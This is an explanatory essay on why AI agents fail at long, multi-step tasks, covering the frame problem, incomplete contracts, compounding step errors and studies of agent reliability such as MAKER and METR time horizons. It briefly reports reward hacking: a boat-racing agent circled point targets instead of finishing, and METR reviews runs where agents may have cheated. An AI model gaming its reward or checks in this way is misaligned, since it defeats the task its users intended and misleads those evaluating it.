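Designers would have trouble specifying what is relevant to each kind of task, because relevance depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that it can now reach the shelf underneath. The robot therefore also needs a way to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, saw an infinite regress here. The robot has to recognise a context by its relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a broader context.

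The flight errand has the same structure. A designer could add a rule to check the weather at connecting airports in winter. But whether a storm matters depends on whether the traveller can arrive a day late, which depends on why they are going, which may depend on whom they are meeting.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, claimed more generally that anything a person believes could turn out to be relevant to what an action will bring about, just as evidence from any field could bear on a scientific theory. A sister's due date, for example, becomes relevant to air fares when the traveller needs a ticket they can change at short notice. Fast search does not remove the difficulty. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins matter to the question.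 An agent could likewise look up an employer's refund policy in a second, but it would first need a reason to think the policy mattered.

In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) wrote that cognitive science had made almost no progress in explaining how people think and form beliefs, perhaps because these processes do not divide into self-contained modules. Steven Pinker replied in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor had confused everyday common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia, and that the gap between human thought and computer models may therefore be illusory. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers sketched a design in which sentences of ordinary language combine the outputs of specialised mental modules, and suggested that a computer could run it in a manageable time.

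Both replies concern whether a computational system could match human common sense. Both are compatible with the view that nobody can write down in advance everything that might matter, which is all the case against complete lists requires. If Pinker is right that common sense is less impressive than Fodor supposed, people presumably overlook relevant things too.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the problem of relevance is still the frame problem. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) defines the frame problem broadly, as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magical powers can think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in context. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original logical problem. If he is right, the name is misleading, and the solution to the logical problem is no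 evidence that anyone has solved the problem of relevance.

### Contracts have the same gaps

Economists encountered this problem when they studied how one person can get another to act on their behalf. Ideally, the two would sign a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that economists and legal scholars have for decades regarded such contracts as routinely impossible to write. In the paper's example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but leaves out some conditions. The parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

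Such gaps arise because people fail to think of some circumstances, and because drafting terms for others can cost more than it is worth. A court may also be unable to verify whether a condition held. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the reward functions that score each outcome for a learning system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

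Their paper is about reward functions, but the same reasons apply to requests. The traveller forgets to mention the employer's rule about refundable tickets. Listing every acceptable departure time would take longer than it is worth. They may also leave the return date open on purpose until they know how the meeting went.

Contracts mostly work despite their gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the surrounding culture and law, which supply unwritten terms. A human travel agent who receives the flight request will not book a 29-hour journey with three changes to save $10, even though the request allows it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in this way. Such systems would avoid the 29-hour journey, since nearly everyone would reject it. They would have more trouble with the loyalty tier or the refund rule, because those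 are facts about one traveller and one employer, which shared norms don't include.

Contract theory also deals with conflicts of interest, which the flight errand need not involve. Human workers have their own interests and may exploit a gap in a contract, whereas an AI agent is meant to share its user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a faulty reward function can still create a conflict. But an agent can book the connection through the storm even when there is no conflict.

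### Forty circumstances

Invented numbers can illustrate how much overlooked circumstances might matter. Suppose the flight errand takes 30 steps, counting each tool call and form entry, and the agent does each one correctly 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that the agent overlooks 40 circumstances, that each has an independent 2% chance of mattering, and that any one that matters spoils the booking.

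The chance that none of the 40 circumstances matters is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so at least one matters about 55% of the time. The agent gets all 30 steps right 97% of the time. Multiplying this by the chance that no circumstance matters gives an overall success rate of about 43%. Perfect steps would raise that only to about 45%, while taking proper account of half the circumstances would raise it to about 65% with no improvement in the steps.

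The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each circumstance had a 0.2% chance of mattering, at least one would matter only 8% of the time. Circumstances can also matter together. For example, a storm makes the connection risky and a refundable ticket and flexible hotel booking more valuable. In the extreme case where all 40 always matter together, the chance that at least one matters falls from 55% to 2%.

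McCarthy raised a deeper objection to assigning probabilities to such things. People who hear the river puzzle settle on the normal interpretation before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so they never form a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Similarly, an outside observer could count the 40 circumstances and estimate how often each one matters, but an agent that has not thought of the storm cannot take into account the 2% chance that it matters.

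### When a question is worth asking

An agent can fill some of the gaps by asking. Let *q* be the chance that the answer would change its choice, *L* the average loss avoided when it does, and *c* the loss from asking, such as the delay. Asking is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, because the agent loses *q* × *L* on average if it doesn't ask and *c* if it does. This assumes that the traveller knows the answer. If they know it only half the time, asking avoids only half as much loss on average.

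Suppose answering each question takes $2 worth of the traveller's time and attention. Based on the invented figures in this table, the agent should ask the first two questions and skip the others.

| Question | Chance the answer changes the choice | Loss avoided if it does | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do you need to arrive? | 20% | $200 | $40 |
| Would you pay $48 more to keep your loyalty tier? | 5% | $300 | $15 |
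| Aisle or window? | 50% | $2 | $1 |
| Is the trip still going ahead? | 0.2% | $214 | $0.43 |

How uncertain the agent is about an answer is a poor guide, on its own, to whether it should ask. The agent can't tell whether the traveller prefers an aisle seat, but little depends on that. It should still ask about the loyalty tier, even if it is fairly confident that the traveller doesn't care, because more depends on the answer.

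The rule also shows why asking about everything fails. Suppose each of the 40 circumstances has a 2% chance of changing the choice, with an average loss of $50. Each question is then worth $1 but takes $2 worth of the traveller's attention, so asking all 40 uses $80 of attention to avoid $40 in expected losses. The real cost would probably be higher, because people who face 40 questions start to answer carelessly. But if every mistake cost the full $214 fare, each question would be worth $4.28, and the agent should keep asking as long as the traveller keeps answering properly.

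One well-chosen question can cover many possible problems. The agent might write, "I'm about to book the $214 flight with a change in Chicago. The nonstop costs $48 more. Is that all right?" If the traveller would recognise 20 of the 40 problems on reading this, there is a 33% chance that at least one of those 20 applies. At $50 per mistake, the question is worth about $17 and still costs about $2. It works because the traveller, who knows about the meeting and the loyalty tier, does part of the search for relevant circumstances.

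Looking up a fact is much cheaper than asking a person. An agent can check a forecast for a fraction of a cent, so under the same rule it should look up hundreds of facts that would not justify interrupting anyone. But an agent can apply the rule only to questions it has thought of, and estimating *q* and *L* itself requires judging what is relevant. Experiments are needed to find out whether current agents ask the questions worth asking.

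### Why checks miss context errors

Retrying helps much less with context errors than with random slips. Suppose random slips spoil 10% of an agent's bookings, and storms that it never thinks to look up spoil another 10%. After a single run, the two problems look equally serious. If the agent makes three attempts and a checker keeps any attempt without a slip, slips spoil only one booking in 1,000. Storms still spoil 10%, because all three attempts miss them. Repeated runs can measure how often real failures recur in this way.

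An agent may also consider the storm in some runs and not in others. More runs raise the chance that at least one gets it right, but a majority vote, the usual way of combining them, can discard that run's answer. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of checking the forecast. In five runs, there is a 67% chance that at least one finds the storm, but only a 6% chance that three or more do, so a majority vote would do worse than a single run. Comparing the reasons each run gives for its choice would work better, since a single mention of a snowstorm may be enough to show which choice is right.

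Asking a second copy of the model to review the booking has a similar weakness. The copy has the same training and usually receives the same request and records, so it is likely to miss the same things. A different model may miss different things, but it can't check the booking against the refund rule either if nobody has supplied that rule. A reviewer with other information, such as a colleague who knows the employer's policy, is more likely to find the problem.

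The finished task also looks correct, because a checking program cannot test for a requirement that its designers left out. The ticket is valid, the date is right and the fare is the lowest on the list, so the program records a success on Thursday. The traveller gets stuck in Chicago on Monday and may blame the weather. If nobody traces the problem back to the booking, the agent's designers never learn that there was an error to correct.

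### How nearly unavoidable?

The ambiguity claim is that some errors of this kind are nearly unavoidable. This is easy to defend over many tasks, since small risks add up over bookings just as they do over steps. For a single booking, the incompleteness of lists proves much less, because the missing items might rarely matter. Suppose a checklist deals with all 40 circumstances but omits 1,000 others. If each of those has one chance in 10,000 of mattering, at least one matters in about 10% of bookings. If each has one chance in a million, the figure is 0.1%. The theoretical arguments show that some items will always be omitted, but not how often those items cause harm.

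People act successfully all day without complete lists. Dennett describes making a midnight sandwich, which requires knowing countless things, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but he considers almost none of them. He suggests that people get by on routines, remembered stories about other people's blunders, and frequent checks of how things are going. People can also reverse many of their choices. If the traveller could repair four in five of the problems afterwards, for instance by changing a flexible ticket, the chance that one of the 40 circumstances does lasting harm would fall from 55% to about 15%.

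These methods reduce the damage but don't make the list complete. Dennett stresses that intelligent people often overlook flaws in their plans that seem obvious in hindsight. AI researchers tried to copy human routines with "frames" and "scripts", which are stored descriptions of typical situations such as a visit to a restaurant. Dennett reports that these systems did well when the world matched the stereotype but typically could not recover when it did not, so a designer had to patch each failure by hand. People have a deeper understanding to fall back on when a routine fails. Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the problem while there is still time to change the ticket.

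Language models have weakened part of the older case. Dreyfus and Fodor were arguing against machines that stored facts as separate sentences and applied explicit rules to them. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text rather than working through a list of facts as R2D1 did. People tend to write about what matters and leave out what doesn't, and the text surely includes many complaints about winter connections in Chicago. A model can therefore pick up a good sense of what usually matters without anyone writing rules for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the frame problem also arises for neural networks, but its account predates today's language models. How well these models judge relevance is now largely an empirical question.

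Training on text still leaves gaps. It can teach a model that employers often require refundable tickets, but not whether this traveller's employer does. It cannot include a rule an airline announced yesterday. And a model that would list snow among the risks of changing planes in Chicago, if asked, may not account for it while filling in a form. As Dennett puts it, a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs, unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

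For some tasks, rules settle in advance which circumstances matter. In chess, the weather and the opponent's loyalty schemes have no bearing on whether a move is legal or wins the game. The same is true of adding up a column of figures or converting a file to another format with a complete specification. The ambiguity claim hardly applies to such tasks, and agents fail at them mostly because of execution errors or a lack of skill.

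People can also agree to limit which circumstances count in an open task. An employer might instruct the agent to book the cheapest refundable fare that arrives before ten in the morning, and to consider nothing else. If the agent follows that instruction and a storm strands the traveller in Chicago, the agent has made no mistake by the employer's rules, but the traveller still misses the meeting. Whoever wrote the rules, rather than the agent, judged what matters, and had to do so before anyone knew about the storm.

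## Controlled experiments with long chains of simple steps

Researchers can give a model a plan and all the relevant facts, so that it only has to follow the plan and any failure must be an execution error or a lack of skill. By lengthening the task until the model fails, they can measure how fast small errors compound and whether the model's success rate follows the formula *p^n*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps.

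### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reduced an agent's work to looking something up and combining it with earlier results. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn (one message to the model and its reply), the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The model is given both the plan, which is the order of the words, and the knowledge, which is the dictionary.

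The main test used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. That means its reliability averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. With a constant 99% per turn, the share would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

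Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long sequences. When they were given each number and only had to add it to a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. Their accuracy was clearly lower when they also had to look up the number. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of a changing total while doing something else, so testing each operation alone would overestimate *p*.

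Larger models lasted many more turns, even though most of the smaller ones had near-perfect scores on the first turn. This fits the formula, under which small gains in per-step reliability allow much longer chains. Some failures were formatting errors rather than wrong sums. Roughly 10% of answers broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B did this more often because it wrote its working in the space reserved for the total.

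The results also depended on how the researchers divided the work into turns. When a model had to add a fixed number of words, they could send one word per turn over many turns or many words per turn over a few. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma 3 12B did best at the extremes and badly in between. So two tests with the same number of additions can give different values of *p* for the same model.

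### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early error didn't count against every later turn. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, this score would have stayed level.

Accuracy could have fallen for two reasons. The model's input grows with every turn, and models often do worse with longer inputs. The model might also be affected by its own earlier mistakes, which remain in that input. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The input stayed about the same length whatever the share, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

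Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The more errors the record contained, the further accuracy fell. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record but still did worse when the record contained errors.

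A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most probable, which after a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples. The problem is similar to the copying driver's drift to the edge of the road, except that the model is partly imitating its own errors.

Self-conditioning matters only after the first mistake, so it makes recovery less likely but doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, which is what the 15-turn result measures. When a single error ruins a task, the experiments with error-free records are more relevant. They suggest that very large models have a fairly steady error rate over the first 100 turns, as the formula assumes, while the error rate of smaller models rises because the input grows.

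Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading notes on failed runs from three agent tests. They estimate that it resembled about 20% of the failures in GAIA (research questions), 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping). In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiments with planted errors. An agent may repeat a bad search because its earlier searches influence it, or because it has misunderstood what the shopper wants and would make the same mistake with an empty record. The researchers also acknowledge that judging which steps in such runs are correct is subjective.

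### Thinking before answering

A thinking model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers suggest that training by reward makes thinking models aim more for a correct result than for a likely continuation. The system also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the remaining reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers gave them a record with written-out reasoning. The researchers tested for immunity to self-conditioning only in the Qwen3 family, so other thinking models may behave differently.

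Asking models to check their own work had mixed results. In one version, the model had to verify its previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

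Thinking also lets a model do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most about six words. Thinking models managed far more, as this table shows. The last column assumes that every addition is equally reliable and that one uncorrected error makes the total wrong.

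| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in about 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in about 540 |

The researchers ran these leading models only 20 to 50 times each to save money, so the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 may be due to chance. GPT-5's lead is too large to be explained that way. All four models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the table doesn't describe the best current systems.

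Adding a list of numbers is also easier than it looks, because a model could in theory add many of them in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplying small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models failed to multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

### Steeper declines in nine models

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from a larger study, with 10,664 runs of nine models. Three of its four tasks give the model a series of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through many assignments, or editing a short string of characters. In the fourth, the tool task, the agent follows a hidden chain from a given starting point, using a tool at each point to find the next one. Each move to the next point counts as one step. A program can check the answers to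 all four tasks against known correct ones, so nobody has to judge the results.

Mittal compared three curves for each combination of model and task: a geometric decline (*p^n*), a sudden drop at some length, and a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations. But the study tested at most five lengths, and only four for the tool task, so it had little data to distinguish between the curves.

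The tool task produced the most severe failures, and they look more like a cliff than a geometric decline. Seven of the nine models always succeeded at two hops (Mittal's text counts eight), but at 16 hops no model succeeded more than a third of the time. These are the results for three of the larger models and GPT-4o mini:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops predicted from the 8-hop result |
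|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The last column gives the formula's prediction for 16 hops, which is the square of the success rate at eight hops because the task is twice as long. Three of the models did much worse than predicted. GPT-4o mini came close, but the formula also predicts about 45% success for it at four hops, where it succeeded every time. Something other than a constant error rate must therefore be involved, such as a limit on how long these models can keep track of where they are.

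The individual figures are imprecise. Every rate in the tool task is close to a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each. If so, Qwen2.5-72B's 13% means two successes in 15, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%. The general decline is still clear, although one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better at 16 hops than at four, probably because of chance or a flaw in the test.

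Mittal also reports that the hazard rate rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But the hazard rate concerns only runs that have not yet failed, while this average seems to include steps after an error. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of its first error at each of 30 steps, and every step after that error were also wrong, its average accuracy would fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten with no change in the hazard rate. Mittal finds that agents rarely recovered from an error, so counting the steps after errors could explain the whole fall from 0.58 to 0.44.

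Another part of the study tests whether the length of the input or the number of steps causes the decline. In the ordinary version, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full record. In a shortened version, it received the same instructions but saw only the recent turns and a carried-over state. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full record and about 50% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters, not the length of the input, and warns companies against cutting an agent's record to save money.

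Sinha and colleagues found, by contrast, that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when given only its most recent turns. Differences between the tasks probably explain the conflicting results. A running sum requires only the last total from earlier turns, so shortening the record removes old mistakes and nothing useful. An agent that tracks several account balances may need earlier turns to find a balance or correct a mistake in the carried-over state. Mittal similarly suggests that shortening the record removes the model's own earlier reasoning. If so, the experiment shows that losing needed information hurts performance, but it is weaker evidence on whether a long input is harmful in itself.

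The study provides little evidence about the best current agents. Most of the models it tested came out in 2024, several are small, and nearly all lack a thinking mode. In 21% of runs, the model produced at least one reply that the testing program could not read as a valid action. Newer models or more forgiving software might avoid many of these failures.

Mittal's projections for other tests are too unreliable to use. Mittal uses the geometric formula to project success rates of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The published figures might be averages over separate curves for each model and task. In that case, the 24% would come from model-task combinations with almost perfect per-step reliability, and the 0.61 average would describe hardly any of the combinations tested.

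### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small model with an ordinary error rate through a chain of more than a million steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* discs takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. Earlier results cited in the paper showed that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six discs (six discs take 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

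The MAKER system uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The input contains no earlier moves, so it stays short and gives the model no history of mistakes to imitate. In the paper's tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs increased.

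MAKER then repeats each call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is correct with probability *p*, votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the correct answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

If 1% of votes are wrong and *k* is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. The next table uses this formula to give the chance that all 1,048,575 moves are correct.

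| Required lead | 10% of votes wrong | 1% of votes wrong | 0.1% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | practically zero | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 votes | practically zero | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | practically zero | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 votes | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by roughly the error rate, so one more vote can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total cost grows with *s* ln *s*. At a 1% error rate, making a task ten times as long increases the required lead by only half a vote on average.

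The cost stays low only if each vote covers a small step. If each vote covered 100 moves and 1% of moves went wrong, about 63% of votes would contain an error, and the system would have to discard or outvote them. Under the paper's formula, this would multiply the cost by about 2.7. Using 1,000 moves per vote would multiply it by about 23,000, because two attempts would almost never agree.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 for short replies, and larger thinking models did not improve on this enough to justify their price. The system solved the 20-disc puzzle without a wrong move.

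Voting works only if separate attempts rarely go wrong on the same step. In a preliminary test of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two attempts. In the full run, however, if the system had accepted every reply, the first two votes would both have been wrong on more moves than expected from independent errors. These shared errors came mainly from very long replies and replies in the wrong format. The error rate rose to around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model had confused itself. MAKER therefore discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has a format mistake, and asks the model again. This removed many of the shared errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

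This result is consistent with the formula *p^n*, because MAKER raises the reliability of each step so far that the chance of failure stays low even over a million steps. But it refutes the stronger claim that a model which errs once in 1,000 steps cannot reliably complete a task of many thousands of steps.

But this result depends on demanding conditions. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also have solved it; they chose the puzzle because the correct move is always known. Each step must be small enough that the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The system must also be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy when each answer names a disc and a peg but harder when the answers are differently worded emails.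 In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, the researchers also let the model divide up the task itself, and they report promising results.

Sinha and colleagues had less success with voting. Taking a majority vote over several attempts per turn improved Gemma 3 12B's running sums only slightly, and much less than written reasoning did. When the task required two additions at once without written reasoning, the models did so badly that the right answer may often not have been the most common one, in which case more votes cannot help. Their voters also shared a record that could contain earlier errors, whereas MAKER's were given only the current position. The difference suggests that how a system prepares each step matters as much as the number of votes.

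### When a checker accepts a wrong result

Many tasks have no single correct reply to vote on, but a system can still check each result and try again if it fails the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out when this keeps a long chain correct. In their model, the system keeps the first result that passes, moves on to the next step, and gives up if a step fails the check *R* times. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and let α be the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of completing *N* steps correctly is then at least

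((1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α))^*N*.

More retries make the system less likely to give up, so the first factor approaches 1. They don't change α, because the system accepts the first result that passes, even if it is wrong. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and nothing later repairs them, a 100-step task succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many retries the system allows.

A longer chain therefore needs a better checker. To guarantee 95% success under these assumptions, fewer than about 0.05% of accepted results can be wrong for a chain of 100 steps, and fewer than about 0.005% for 1,000. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the check rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, and each of 100 steps allows up to 12 attempts. The task then succeeds more than 95.6% of the time with fewer than 200 attempts on average, so frequent rejections do less harm than a few wrong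 acceptances.

These are mathematical results, and the paper's experiments don't test them directly. The experiments use whole answers to mathematics problems and continue even when no candidate passes. The formula also doesn't distinguish between reasons for accepting a wrong result. α includes both missed arithmetic slips, which a better checker might catch, and accepted bookings that break a rule nobody gave the checker.

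### Errors in teams of agents

MAKER splits a task among many small calls, but other systems give larger parts to several agents that each make their own plans. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and the system combines their final results. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and reviews it. In a decentralised team, agents exchange messages as equals. In a hybrid team, agents have a coordinator but can also message each other directly. The study covered 260 combinations of design, model and test, and every design had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

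Teams helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a centralised team improved on the single agent's score by 80.8%. On planning in a crafting game, where each action depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. These changes are relative, so a 70% reduction would take a success rate from 50% to 15%. The fixed token budget explains part of the loss, since each agent in a team has fewer tokens to reason with and must use some of them for messages. Teams also tended to lower scores when a single agent already scored above about 45%.

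Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times because the coordinator caught some mistakes before combining the results. These figures are what they call "trace-level" measures, which use the tokens in the record of a run to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent. If the single agent failed on more than 6% of tasks, that would put the team's failure rate above 100%.

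*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates how often a task fails when *n* agents each do a separate part and any error spoils the whole. If each agent errs with probability *p*, the failure rate is at most *np*. With five agents and a 5% error rate, the task fails about 23% of the time. A coordinator that caught and repaired three in four errors would reduce this to about 6%. But a single agent that did all five parts with the same reliability would also fail 23% of the time. Errors compound because the task has several parts, and using several agents changes the failure rate only if it affects how often errors occur or how many get caught.

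One agent can also pass its error on to others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. In teams arranged as a chain, the statement spread from one agent to the next. Agents that received it from several others were more likely to adopt it, because each repetition gave them another chance. This resembles the planted-error experiment with running sums, except that the mistakes came from other agents. The result also casts doubt on using agreement between agents as a check, since they may agree only because they share a source.

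The coordinator's advantage is easiest to explain for mistakes it can detect, such as two agents reporting different revenue for the same company. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. Their results are therefore a better guide to which design suits a task than to how well that design will perform.

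### Chains without a supplied plan

In the running-sum and Hanoi experiments, the model was given the procedure to follow. *LongCoT* tests whether models can solve problems where they have to work out the steps themselves. Its 2,500 problems, written by experts, cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short and has an answer that a program can verify, but solving it requires many interdependent steps and tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. *LongCoT* reports that leading models can solve each step in isolation.

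When the benchmark was released in 2026, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Both were leading models at the time, but newer models have since replaced them, so these scores are not the current limit.

The low scores are compatible with high reliability at each step. If a problem needed 100 correct steps and a model could not repair any errors, a success rate of 9.8% would mean each step was about 97.7% reliable. With 1,000 steps, the figure would be 99.8%. But the model may also have chosen a poor order of steps, lost track of an intermediate result or given up on a promising line. Since each model makes its own plan, the final score doesn't show whether a failure came from the plan or from its execution. The running-sum task supplies the plan, so it tests only how well a model carries it out.

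### The experimenter's choice of what matters

Even in *LongCoT*, the problem statement determines the correct answer. The other experiments also supply the relevant facts directly. In Mittal's tool task, the agent has to discover the chain, but it knows it can do so by inspecting each point. None of these tests includes a relevant circumstance that the researchers overlooked, because the answer key would then be wrong. An agent that fails these tests has probably made execution errors or lacks a skill, but one that passes could still make context errors in a less controlled setting.

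Some of the methods that succeed in these experiments might make context errors more likely. MAKER improves reliability partly by giving each call only the strategy, the position and the last move. This is harmless in the puzzle because nothing else affects which move is correct. If a flight-booking system did the same, the call that compares fares would not include the traveller's message about a noon meeting unless a designer had decided to pass it on. All the calls voting on a flight would lack that message, so even a large majority could choose the wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues limit their claims to execution and note that deciding how to approach a task may involve "irreducible step-wise uncertainty".

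Sinha and colleagues introduce their experiment with the example of an agent that books flights. In their sample plan, the agent checks each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, applies any discounts or reward programmes, and then chooses by cost and travel time. An agent could carry out this plan perfectly for every flight and still book a connection through Chicago during a snowstorm, because the plan does not include checking the weather.

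## Success rates as tasks get longer

In the controlled experiments, a longer task repeats the same simple operation more times. Realistic tasks have no such common unit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, compares them by how long a skilled person would take. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason for focusing on length: agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

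### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. People who fail don't affect the figure, even if most people abandon the task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses other evidence, such as experts' estimates.

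The agent then attempts each task six times. Programs score the results, and human reviewers examine runs in which the agent may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that predicts its success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)^*b*),

where *T* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

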